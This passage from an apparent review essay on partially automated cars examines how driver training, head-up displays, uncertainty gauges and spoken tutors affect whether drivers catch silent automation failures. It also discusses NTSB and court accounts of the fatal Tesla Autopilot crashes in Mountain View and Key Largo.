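Getting drivers to look at the road proved fairly easy. In the group without reminders, more than a third looked away or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at least once, and one driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. None of the 16 drivers with a manual and reminders looked away for that long. Reminders also got drivers to hold the wheel.

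Neither looking nor holding the wheel ensured that drivers acted. In the third experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't have to. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel before they hit the obstacle.

Teaching drivers the relevant limit also did not ensure that they acted on it. The half-hour lesson explained that the car did not detect objects on the road, and described a case in which the driver had to brake or steer around an obstacle and could then let the automation continue. Most participants had this lesson between one day and two weeks before the drive. On the track, after half an hour of faultless automation, 16 of the 60 still failed to avoid an obstacle of the kind they had learned about.

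Eleven of the 16 said they had realized too late that they needed to act. One driver recalled thinking at first that the car might handle it. Across the second and third experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to deal with the situation at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have reported high trust to explain why they hadn't braked.

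Victor and colleagues argue convincingly that the trust drivers build up while a car drives well may override what they have learned about its limits. A driver can know that the car doesn't detect objects, and would say so in a test, yet still expect it to stop for an object ahead because it has handled everything else.

The lesson also told drivers that they were responsible and had to intervene when needed, so stressing responsibility is not a complete solution either. In DeGuzman's simulator, part of the benefit came from drivers looking away less. But drivers who are already looking at the obstacle also need to stop expecting the car to deal with it.

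We can't tell from the crash rates how much the lesson helped. The rates were 31% among the 16 drivers given the manual and 27% among the 60 assigned the longer lesson, but with groups this small, the true difference could be large in either direction. No uninstructed group faced the obstacle in a car that would not brake. Perhaps many more drivers would have crashed without the lesson, since 44 of the 60 assigned to it avoided the obstacle.

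The setting may also have made crashes more likely. All the drivers worked for Volvo, two test leaders sat in the car, and the obstacle was either a bag or a balloon car. Two of the five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and some participants thought hitting it would probably not be dangerous. People might be less willing to wait and see on a public road.

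### Deciding when to switch the automation on

Researchers at the University of Southampton had more success with a different decision, whether to switch the automation on. They imagined a system that could drive by itself in good conditions but needed some supervision in others. They called it Level 4, although it would require more of the driver than that label implies.

In *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023) compared two groups of 48 drivers. Both groups read an owner's manual, and one also took an online course modelled on hazard perception training, in which learner drivers practise spotting dangers in video clips. After each of the course's 20 clips, drivers said whether it was safe to switch the automation on and then saw the right answer.

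The course improved these judgements more than the manual alone did. But in five of the hardest situations, including glare, potholes and sharp bends, between 35% and 47% of drivers still wrongly thought the automation was safe to use after training, down from between 73% and 97% before.

*Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters* (Merriman, Revell and Plant, 2023) tested whether better judgements carried over to driving, using 45 other drivers in a simulator. Fifteen had no training, 15 read the manual, and 15 took the online course and learned a routine called RUDPA, for recognize, understand, decide, prepare and act. Each person drove by hand on a motorway until an alert announced that the automation was available, then had two minutes to decide whether to use it.

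| Mistake | No training | Manual | Course and routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on despite potholes | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Switched on despite debris | 6 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Switched on despite glare | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Left off on a suitable road | 3 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| All mistakes | 32 of 75 | 20 of 75 | 18 of 75 |

Drivers trained with the course and those trained with the manual made about equally good decisions, and both groups did significantly better than the untrained one. The course group found the decisions less mentally demanding than the manual group did and gave fuller reasons for them.

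Most of the improvement involved glare. On everything else, the untrained drivers made 20 mistakes, the manual readers 19 and the course group 16. Glare is a good subject to teach because drivers notice it but may not realize that it affects the car. Several untrained drivers reasoned that if they could see, so could the automation, a mistake that one sentence of instruction corrects.

Potholes were harder. None of the ten trained drivers who still switched the automation on mentioned the road surface when explaining why. Merriman and colleagues couldn't tell whether these drivers had missed the potholes or seen them and thought they didn't matter. With debris, most of the drivers who made the wrong choice noticed the first object, drove past it and then switched the automation on, not expecting more debris further along.

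The conditions of the study may explain why a manual worked here when Boelhouwer and colleagues' description didn't. The Southampton drivers read the manual shortly before driving. They had up to 45 minutes to read it, although most took about 15, and then had plenty of time for each decision. The simulator stopped as soon as they had decided, so they never experienced a long, faultless drive that might have weakened what they had learned.

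### Practising a takeover

Researchers can also teach drivers a fixed sequence of steps for taking control when the car asks them to. Merriman and colleagues mention two earlier memory aids for handovers and takeovers, CHAT and HazLanFuSea. They hope drivers will be able to use RUDPA for takeovers as well, and so have only one routine to remember.

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, tested how much drivers benefit from practice in addition to explanation. The 48 participants had held a licence for no more than a year and had never used driver assistance. In a simulator, they did other tasks under conditional automation (Level 3) until the car issued a takeover request.

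All the drivers learned the basics of using the system. One group of 16 learned only this. Another 16 also discussed real crashes, learned about the system's limits and the effects of distraction, and studied a driver's legal responsibilities. The last 16 did all of this and practised the steps of a takeover.

Both groups with extra training looked back at the road and took over faster than the basic group (p < .0001 for each), so explanation was enough to speed drivers up. The group that practised also steered more smoothly, scanned a wider area, took fewer glances away from the road lasting over two seconds and reported a lower workload. Trust in the automation was similar in all three groups, so Wang and colleagues suggested that the gains came from better skills.

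The evidence for faster reactions is strong, but the evidence for some of the other results is weaker. The p-values for scanning, long glances and steering ranged from .03 to .049, and with so many measures, a few could be that low by chance. All the participants were new drivers, who may have had more to gain from practice than experienced ones.

Hands-on practice doesn't always make people respond faster. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, people who had driven the real car took an average of 9.8 seconds to respond to the limits of cruise control, compared with 5.6 seconds for those who had been passengers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that driving an unfamiliar car with unfamiliar systems may have left people with less attention for the lesson. The drivers also went round the track only once with each system, so they had little chance to make any response automatic.

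### Why silent failures are harder to teach

A takeover request signals when the driver should act. The driver can then follow the same steps whatever caused the request, and a trainer can repeat the exercise until the steps become familiar. Zhang and colleagues summarize a 2012 study by Koustanaï and colleagues that fits this pattern, using a collision warning system that also alerts drivers when they need to act. Drivers who practised with the system in a simulator understood it better and behaved more safely than those who only read the manual.

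Choosing when to switch the automation on is also relatively easy to teach, because the driver is still in control, has time to think, and can leave it off if unsure. In the Southampton simulator, an alert also prompted drivers to make this choice.

RUDPA begins with recognizing the car's alert, so a driver who waits for an alert will never start the routine when the failure is silent. In a cut-out, the only signal is that the car isn't braking, after many miles in which it has braked every time.

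Lessons about silent failures are also harder to retain than lessons about takeover requests. Each takeover request gives the driver practice, but a driver who has learned that the car may miss a stationary obstacle may not see it happen for years, and may forget the lesson in the meantime. Victor and colleagues' results suggest that half an hour of good driving by the car may be enough to weaken the effect of a lesson, even if the driver still remembers it.

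Trainers could let drivers experience silent failures in a simulator or on a track. The second experiment with the cut-out was a small test of this. Halfway through the drive, the car slowly drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag. Seeing the car make one mistake evidently didn't prepare everyone for a different one, though without a comparison group there is no way to tell whether it helped some of them.

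People might learn more from repeated failures of the same kind, as they did in the assembly-line game. A good test, which none of these experiments ran, would show drivers several cut-outs in which the car fails to brake, then give them hours of faultless driving, perhaps spread over weeks, before the next one.

Training could also teach drivers a fixed response to a visible cue, such as widening the gap whenever a van blocks the view. The Southampton drivers learned a similar rule, which was to leave the automation off in glare. With such a rule, drivers wouldn't need to know whether the car was about to fail. But they would have to notice the van as readily as the Southampton drivers noticed the glare, and most of Zhang and colleagues' drivers did not respond when a vehicle ahead hid the lane line.

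## Experiments with displays and explanations

A trained driver has to remember a limit of the software and recognize, on the road, when it applies. A car could spare the driver some of this work by displaying what it has detected and what it is about to do. In simulators, such displays have helped some drivers catch failures that came without a warning. But they often raise drivers' trust in the car, and they give drivers one more thing to watch.

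### How a missing box reveals an error

Wang and colleagues tested such displays in an experiment reported with their account of silent failures. Forty-eight drivers, all familiar with driver assistance, sat in a simulator that played recorded drives as if the car were driving itself. The simulator overlaid graphics on the view of the road, as an augmented-reality head-up display does by projecting images onto the windscreen.

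Twelve drivers saw coloured boxes around objects the car had supposedly detected: blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for traffic lights and signs. Another twelve saw a green line along the path the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds, with shading to show its safety margin. Twelve saw both, and twelve saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

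If a pedestrian is about to step into the road, a driver who sees both kinds of graphics can work out a lot about what the car will do.

| Box around the pedestrian? | Planned path | What the driver can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Stops short or goes around | The car is probably coping |
| Yes | Runs through the pedestrian | The car has detected the pedestrian but doesn't plan to avoid them |
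| No | Runs through the pedestrian | The car has probably not detected the pedestrian |
| No | Stops short or goes around | The car may be slowing for some other reason |

The driver can't distinguish the first two cases from the boxes alone. The path alone shows that the car is heading for the pedestrian but not why, and the reason hardly matters when the right response is to brake.

Each driver faced six silent failures, in which the car sounded no alarm. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or a parked car pulling out. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first, as when a pedestrian emerged from behind an advertising board. The overlay left out the box, drew a path through the hazard, or did both, depending on what the driver's display normally included.

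### What the drivers caught

Wang and colleagues report that drivers caught 85.5% of the failures. That rate is based on 218 recorded outcomes, although 48 drivers facing six failures each should have produced 288. If drivers had missed all of the other 70, the rate would be 65%.

To be counted as catching a failure, a driver only had to turn the wheel by more than 10 degrees, or press the brake pedal past a tenth of its travel, before the collision. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event, so drivers never had to avoid the hazard. On average, the takeover came 1.1 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 15 metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, so some of the takeovers counted as successes would probably have come too late.

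Drivers also rated their situation awareness and their trust in the car after each event. The table gives the differences from drivers who had no display.

| Display | Situation awareness (average 5.2, highest score 7) | Trust (average 46, highest score 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.61 higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 higher |
| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 higher |

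Drivers' awareness was also 0.45 points higher with boxes alone than with boxes and path together. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display gave drivers too much to take in.

None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers caught the failures. Light and visibility mattered far more. After allowing for other factors, the odds of catching a failure were about 15 times as high by day as at night, and about nine times as high when the hazard was in plain view as when it wasn't. A 15-fold difference in odds can be a much smaller difference in percentages, such as 97% of failures caught by day and 68% at night. Drivers also took over about a second earlier when they could see the hazard from the start.

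A path analysis suggests that the displays helped indirectly. It estimates how much a display raises awareness and how much awareness raises the chance of catching a failure, and multiplies the two. For the boxes, this gives 0.840 × 0.512 = 0.43 on the model's scale, which is statistically significant. The indirect effects of the planned path (0.33) and the combined display (0.21) were also significant. But for the planned path, the model also estimated a direct effect of −0.34, which cancels the indirect benefit. That direct effect is too uncertain to show that the planned path did harm, but the experiment gives little reason to think that it helped drivers overall when shown alone.

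The indirect effects depend on awareness ratings that drivers gave after each event. A driver who has just caught a failure may well report greater awareness than one who has just missed it. The ratings would then partly reflect success rather than explain it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

With only 12 drivers for each display, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The researchers estimated that it had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. The drivers were also unusually well prepared, because each had practised with one silent failure on their assigned display before facing six more in the experiment. The drivers in Volvo's test-track study had half an hour of nearly or completely faultless driving before the obstacle appeared, which is closer to what owners experience. The simulator results are therefore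 better evidence that people can read a display when they expect trouble than that they will keep checking one for months.

### More trust in a car that is failing

Seeing the planned path raised drivers' trust, which is odd because they gave their ratings just after the car had failed. Colley (2023) calls trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do, and overtrust when it exceeds that. Drivers who have watched a car plan a path through a pedestrian should presumably trust it less.

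Drivers could reasonably feel more comfortable with a car that shows its plans, because it is easier to supervise even if it makes just as many mistakes. But a general trust score may mix trust in the car with drivers' trust in their own ability to catch its errors. If the higher score means that drivers expect fewer mistakes, they may look at the display less often, which would make it less likely to help.

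*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (2022), a study of malfunctions in partially automated city driving, also found higher trust with graphics laid over the road than with the comparison display. The graphics had more potential to prevent crashes, but many crashes occurred with either display. The researchers concluded that partially automated cars in cities need some fallback besides the driver.

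### Showing where the car will go

The best evidence for displaying the planned path comes from a simulator experiment that compared two head-up displays. One constantly marked where the car would be in one, two and three seconds, while the other drew an arrow only when the car was about to change its path. Both showed a yellow triangle about eight seconds ahead of any obstacle the car had detected.

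In almost 20 minutes of driving, the car avoided one obstacle by itself and then failed to detect another. Of the 21 drivers with the constant display, 19 avoided this second obstacle, compared with 13 of the 23 who saw only changes. The drivers with the constant display also took hold of the wheel earlier, on average 4.0 seconds before the collision point instead of 2.2 seconds.

The triangle was missing for both groups, so every driver had a sign that the car hadn't detected the obstacle. Ten of the 23 drivers with the occasional arrow still hit it. People seem to notice a path that runs into something more easily than they notice a missing symbol. This is a reason to doubt that a missing box will be enough on its own, although it may be easier to spot than a missing triangle because each box belongs to a particular object.

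All the participants worked for the carmaker that ran the experiment, and each encountered only one undetected obstacle. Still, the difference was large, and the long uneventful stretch beforehand made this a harder test than one with a failure every few minutes.

Drivers can also read a planned path correctly when they have nothing else to do. In an online experiment, 394 people in Australia looked at photographs of traffic with the car's intended path drawn on them and decided whether a human needed to intervene. They were right 87% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Adding boxes around detected road users made no significant difference. The participants had time and a reason to study the path, so drivers on the road would probably misjudge such a display at least 13% of the time.

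### Displays of uncertainty

A car can show how confident it is instead of showing its plans. Designers have tried symbols, light strips and changes of colour. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning* cites earlier work in which hue conveyed uncertainty about the planned path especially well.

*Beyond mere take-over requests*, a review by Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), describes a simulator study by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath in which a symbol appeared in unclear situations, such as when the vehicle ahead was driving between two lanes. When the automation then failed, drivers who had seen the symbol intervened with more time to spare. Other studies in the review also found that drivers who received an indication of the automation's uncertainty were better prepared for critical situations.

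In *Human Automation Coordination*, a master's thesis from the University of Toronto, Hopkins (2019) examined when such a display is most useful. One group of drivers had a gauge of the automation's reliability that began to fall 26 seconds before each failure, a second got a takeover request six seconds before it, and a third had no display. Some failures happened at intersections, where drivers could learn to expect them, while others had no visible cue.

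Both displays improved takeovers compared with no display. At the intersections, drivers with the gauge steered more smoothly than those who got a takeover request. When there was no visible cue, the gauge had no clear advantage over the request. According to Hopkins, the falling gauge prompted drivers to look up, and they could then see from the intersection what to prepare for. Without a cue, they could only wait for the gauge to drop below its threshold, so they used it like an ordinary alarm. Such a gauge seems to work best when drivers also know something about where the car fails.

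However, the gauge fell before every failure and at no other time. Hopkins recommends testing one that also falls when nothing goes wrong, as a real one would. A gauge that stays high before a failure is more dangerous than one that falls unnecessarily. If the software does not detect a stopped van, for example, the gauge may stay high while the car drives towards the van. A driver who has learned to rely on the gauge could then be worse off than one who never had it. This is a realistic concern, because drivers with either display trusted the automation more than those without one.

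### Asking the driver to watch

A car can detect that it is approaching a place where it is likely to make a mistake, though it may not detect the mistake itself. Lu and colleagues used this idea in a simulated car with conditional automation, which let its driver play a game on a tablet. Twelve seconds before each pedestrian crossing, the car issued a monitoring request, a spoken "Please monitor" with an eye-shaped symbol. If it detected pedestrians in the road, it issued a takeover request seven seconds later. The monitoring request relied on a map, not on the sensors detecting anyone.

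The 38 drivers included in the analysis tried the car with and without monitoring requests. With the requests, they braked 0.44 seconds sooner after the takeover request. At 8 metres per second squared, an extra 0.44 seconds of braking reduces speed by about 13 km/h. Most had their eyes on the road when they had to act, and some had already put their hands on the wheel without being asked. They braked unnecessarily at only one of the 114 crossings where no pedestrian appeared. They also found the drive less demanding with monitoring requests, and 31 of the 38 preferred having them.

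In a final drive, the car asked drivers to monitor but then failed to issue a takeover request when pedestrians stepped out. Three of the 38 drivers hit them. All three had their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request. The other drivers braked later and harder than they had at the last crossing with a takeover request, despite having had more practice by then.

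Lu and colleagues had told all the drivers that a takeover request would come only if the car detected the danger. But the car had issued one every time until then, and the drivers seem to have learned to respond to the request more than to the pedestrians. As on Volvo's test track, getting drivers to look at the danger did not ensure that they acted.

The driver of a Level 2 car should already be watching the road, so a monitoring request would have to mark the places that need extra attention. Carmakers could choose these places from the pooled records of many cars. The frequency of requests would matter a great deal. Lu and colleagues cite work by Tijerina and others in which drivers took notifications less seriously when they came often and needed no response, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. In the simulator's main drives, pedestrians crossed at two of every five crossings, but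 on real roads a driver might obey hundreds of requests before one was needed.

### A tutor that speaks up at the right place

After a written description of the limits had not seemed to help drivers, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues tried giving the same kind of information during the drive. *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (2020) compared a spoken tutor with a brochure that drivers read for ten minutes beforehand.

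The tutor introduced each function on a quiet stretch of road, with pictures projected on the windscreen. When the driver approached a situation where a particular limit applied, such as fog, the tutor reminded them of that limit but never told them whether to switch the automation off. Afterwards it commented on the driver's decision, and its comments were longer when the road was quiet.

Nineteen drivers had the tutor and 19 had the brochure. The tutor was active only in the first session. A second session followed after ten minutes and a third after two weeks, when 11 drivers from each group returned. In each session, half of the situations required the driver to take over. The table shows counts of unsafe reliance, when drivers left the automation on in a situation it couldn't handle, and needless takeovers, when they had it off in a situation it could have handled.

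| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reliance, brochure | 27 | 16 | 6 |
| Unsafe reliance, tutor | 13 | 12 | 2 |
| Needless takeovers, brochure | 38 | 16 | 7 |
| Needless takeovers, tutor | 33 | 14 | 15 |
| Sensitivity, brochure | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Sensitivity, tutor | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

As in DeGuzman's survey, sensitivity runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The figures here are rough estimates from the counts, again assuming a bell curve.

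While the tutor was active, it helped drivers tell safe situations from unsafe ones. The clearest case was a pedestrian hidden behind a bus, where 12 of the 19 brochure readers made the wrong decision, compared with 3 of the 19 drivers with the tutor. In that situation, drivers with the tutor also took over earlier, on average 6.2 seconds before the possible collision, compared with 3.7 seconds for the brochure readers.

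By the third session, the two groups could distinguish the situations about equally well. The drivers who had used the tutor still relied on the automation less often when it was unsafe, but they also took over unnecessarily more often. Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest that hearing so much about the car's limits made these drivers more cautious. The tutor's lasting effect may therefore have been caution, with both groups learning from practice where the car failed. Their practice was unusually informative, since half of the situations required a takeover and drivers who got one wrong could hear a crash.

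Caution is still useful if it prevents crashes. The tutor group had fewer crashes in every session (20 vs. 24, 5 vs. 10, and 1 vs. 5), but none of the differences was statistically significant. A tutor that stayed in the car could also keep reminding drivers of the limits, and its makers could revise it with each software update.

Building such a tutor would be harder than simulating one. In the experiment, a researcher triggered the feedback on drivers' decisions by hand. A real car would have to recognize on its own that a bus is blocking its view, though this should be easier than detecting the pedestrian behind it. The tutor, like a manual, could cover only the limits that engineers already knew about.

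### Reasons in words

A driver who has to take over may not have time to listen to an explanation. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) tested when a car should give its reasons. In a simulator, 23 people aged 21 to 29 played a game on a tablet until a beep signaled them to take over. The experiment compared four versions: the beep alone, a beep with a warning 15 seconds earlier, a beep followed by a spoken explanation, and a beep with an earlier warning that included the explanation. One explanation was that a car ahead had been changing lanes erratically and its driver might be ill or drunk.

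Thirteen participants liked the early warning with an explanation best, and 16 ranked the beep alone last. But the participants as a group did not rank it significantly higher than the early warning alone, so most of the benefit may have come from having more time. Eight people said the early warning with an explanation took too long or contained too much information. When the explanation followed the beep, some found it distracting, and one participant reported forgetting to take over because of it.

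Wiehr and colleagues concentrated on what people preferred, so their results don't show whether explanations made people drive more safely. They also admit that a car could hardly predict 30 seconds ahead that someone nearby will run a red light. A car can explain roadworks well in advance because they are on a map, but it can't do that for a cut-out.

Some recent driving models can give reasons in ordinary language, for example that the car is slowing for a cyclist. Such a reason helps a driver predict errors only if it is faithful, meaning it describes what caused the action. A network can learn to drive sensibly and give sensible explanations without the explanations depending on the driving. For example, a car that had learned to recognize orange safety shirts, as in Koopman's warning, could report that it was slowing for road workers. Its driver would wrongly expect it to slow for workers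 in dark jackets too.

Engineers can check a stated reason by changing the scene. If the stated reason for slowing down is a cyclist, and the car still slows when they remove the cyclist from the recorded drive, the cyclist was not the reason, or not the only one. Drivers can't do this on the road, and a fluent explanation may convince them even if it is false. The experiments on spoken explanations and on the tutor used messages that researchers wrote, so they can't show whether the explanations a model generates are faithful or help people predict its errors.

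Even a faithful explanation covers only what the car has taken into account. If the car has missed a stopped van, it may report that it is keeping its speed because the road is clear. A driver who can see the van would know something is wrong, just as they would if the display showed no box around it. But a sentence takes a couple of seconds to hear, which is about as long as the driver has to react in a cut-out. Written or spoken explanations are likely to be more useful after a drive, when the driver has time to compare them with what happened.

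### The cost in attention

A display cannot warn the driver of an error that the car has not detected. It can only show what the car has detected and what it plans to do, leaving the driver to compare that with the road. This makes errors easier to find, but the driver still has to look for them, even though there are usually none.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a missing box was a much better sign of danger than it would be in traffic. If a driver passes 500 pedestrians a week and the car fails to detect one in 10,000, the driver would have to check the boxes for 20 weeks, on average, to find one missing, and few people would keep that up. Real boxes might also sometimes disappear for harmless reasons, such as a pedestrian passing behind a tree, and drivers would soon learn to ignore the gaps.

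According to studies reviewed by Lu and colleagues, continuous displays take up attention, and drivers may neglect them when they want to do something else. Graphics on the windscreen at least keep the driver's eyes near the road. In the study of malfunctions in city driving, drivers with the augmented-reality display spent less of their time looking at the instrument cluster. But graphics that cover the road can draw attention away from it, which may be why drivers in Wang and colleagues' study reported lower awareness with boxes and a path than with boxes alone.

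A planned path is easier to monitor than a set of boxes, because the driver follows one line instead of a dozen objects, and the line lies where a driver should be looking anyway. It also works whatever the cause of the error, as long as the display shows the path the software has actually planned, but it would not reveal a fault in the steering or brakes, or a plan that changed at the last moment.

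Designers could reduce the clutter by highlighting only some objects. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 20 people in a simulator and found that the effect of highlighting depended on the traffic, the type of object and where it was. But a selective display makes silent failures hard to catch, because when a pedestrian isn't highlighted, the driver can't tell whether the car has classified them as unimportant or has not detected them at all.

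## What crash investigations show

Crash investigators study failures that nobody caught, whereas researchers who test drivers stage a failure and watch the response. Investigators use the car's records, phone data and witnesses to work out what the driver knew and did. In the two best-documented Tesla crashes, both drivers already knew about a relevant limit of the system, but neither was watching the road when it came into play.

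### A failure the driver had reported

On 23 March 2018, an Apple software engineer was commuting through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. At one interchange, a paved triangle separates the lane he was using from an exit lane on the left. The car steered into the triangle and hit the crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier, and the engineer died in hospital.

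The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before a crash in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

| Time before impact | Distance from the cushion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | More than 560 feet | The car followed another vehicle at about 65 mph |
| 5.9 seconds | 560 feet | Autopilot steered left, towards the triangle |
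| 3.9 seconds | 375 feet | The car no longer detected a vehicle ahead and sped up from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph |
| 0 | 0 | The car hit the cushion at 71 mph |

In this silent failure, the car gave no warning and did not brake, because Tesla had designed its collision warning and emergency braking to react to vehicles, not roadside equipment. Investigators never established exactly why the car steered left. The line on the right side of the triangle had worn away in places, though a person could still easily see the lines on both sides. Tesla's engineers thought the software had briefly lost track of its lane or followed the stronger line on the left.

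The driver's family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered towards the same triangle many times. Four days before the crash, he texted the friend that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The NTSB searched 15 days of the car's records, looking only at his morning commute, and found two matching events, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times the car steered left and he steered it back within two seconds. The records had no GPS positions, so investigators inferred the place from his routine.

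The driver knew where the failure happened and which way the car would go, which is more than most drivers can have known about a failure. He had also seen it continue after a software update, which a service centre installed on 12 March, between the two recorded events. But it didn't happen every day. If the car went wrong on two mornings in 15, he had roughly an even chance of getting through a five-day working week without seeing it ((13/15)^5 ≈ 0.49).

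He also had time to act. On the earlier mornings, he had corrected the car within two seconds of it starting to steer left. This time, the car was still 375 feet from the cushion after two seconds. Hard braking from 62 mph takes about 180 feet, so he could have waited almost another two seconds and still stopped. He had much more time than a driver has in the cut-out described earlier.

He probably wasn't watching the road. A strategy game was the frontmost app on his phone when the car crashed, and the phone's data use over the previous 11.5 minutes matched online play. The phone's logs show the game was active during his commute every day that week, including the day of the near miss and the three mornings between it and the crash. Investigators couldn't tell whether he was holding the phone when the car crashed. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that Autopilot steered into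 the triangle because of its limitations, and the driver didn't respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on the automation. It added that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash.

The driver could have saved himself by acting on what he knew before he reached the interchange. For example, he could have switched Autopilot off a mile early every morning, much as Tesla owners interviewed about their takeovers did where lanes merged or split. To catch the error as it happened, he had to notice that he was approaching the interchange, and someone absorbed in a game can easily miss a landmark. A spoken reminder based on the car's location might have been enough, but the car didn't have one for that spot.

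### Was familiarity a cause?

The NTSB ruled out several factors in the driver's actions, including "familiarization with the vehicle and roadway". The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), a British professional body, disagreed in *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, arguing that he may have trusted the system too much because he was familiar with it. His mental model came from the times the car had stayed in control, and even the near misses may have strengthened it, because none had ended in a collision.

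The CIEHF also objected to the word "distraction", which suggests a momentary lapse from a main task. This driver seems to have used his phone deliberately and perhaps for long periods, which the institute would call inattention. It thought the NTSB's label discouraged investigators from asking why he had stopped supervising.

This dispute is partly about what "familiar" means. The NTSB asked whether the driver was new to the car or the road. He was new to neither, having driven the car since November, watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time and passed the interchange several times a week. The CIEHF asked what he had learned from this experience. The NTSB partly answers this question when it mentions overreliance and complacency, so the two bodies disagree less than they first appear to.

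The evidence is consistent with the CIEHF's account but doesn't prove it. Playing a game on the mornings after a near miss suggests that the driver trusted the car, but his text message suggests alarm. He may instead have learned that he could correct the car's mistakes in two seconds. He would then have been trusting himself more than the software, and his experience supported that trust until the morning of the crash.

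The CIEHF wants regulators to consider requiring training before people use a Level 2 car. A course seems unlikely to have helped this driver, who knew more about the failure than any instructor could have told him. The case fits better with the CIEHF's other main proposal, that a partially automated car should not operate unless it can reliably check that the driver is watching the road.

Drivers could in principle learn from earlier crashes, even if the people involved in them could not. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot struck a semitrailer in Williston, Florida. Nearly three years later, another drove into the side of a semitrailer in Delray Beach, also in Florida, killing its driver. The NTSB attributed the second crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it again blamed on overreliance on Autopilot. It did not report whether the second driver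 had heard of the first crash. Even if he had, he would still have needed to be watching the road when the truck pulled out.

### What the Key Largo driver expected

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was near the end of a 100-mile commute to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

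The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the federal court in Miami, describes what McGee knew about Autopilot. He testified that he understood that it did not make the car self-driving and that he was responsible for driving safely at all times. He also knew that the car would not stop for stop signs or traffic lights. But according to the plaintiffs' summary of his testimony, he believed that it would help him avoid collisions, and that if there was a parked car "it would stop and not hit it".

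Many of the owners in DeGuzman's survey believed much the same about their cruise control.

McGee understood the driver's role and knew that the car would not stop by itself at a stop sign, which was the first limit he met. The junction was a few miles from his home, and he accepted that he would have had a clear view of it for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at 62 mph, if he had been looking. He could therefore have foreseen that the car would not stop, but only if he had thought of the junction before he bent down.

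McGee's mistaken belief about parked cars may explain why reaching for his phone did not seem dangerous to him. Cummings, whose tests of three Model 3s are described earlier, was an expert witness for the plaintiffs. Cummings thought McGee had felt that the car would make up for his inattention, though McGee had not put it that way. Cummings also accepted that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign in cars without the system.

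Frequent warnings hadn't changed his habits. In three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts", when the car withdrew Autopilot because he was inattentive. He often then pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another. Like the drivers in the month-long Autopilot study, he had learned how the reminders worked and used that knowledge to get around them.

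### How the jury divided the blame

In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports an award of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

McGee's expectations of Autopilot had helped the case reach a jury. He admitted that he had not been driving safely, but Judge Beth Bloom wrote that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025).

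In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In July, business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

The Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It says ordinary consumers knew they had to supervise such systems and would not expect a car to take back control while they were steering and pressing the accelerator. If McGee's testimony is accurate, he is a counterexample to this claim about what drivers believe. The Chamber also says in its brief that he "overrode every safety feature", which goes further than the court's account. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency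 braking, and Autopilot was still steering until about 1.65 seconds before the impact.

A verdict like this is weak evidence about whether drivers can foresee failures, because the jurors had to decide who should pay under Florida law. They could think both that McGee should have known better and that Tesla should have expected people to make his mistake.

### A foot on the accelerator

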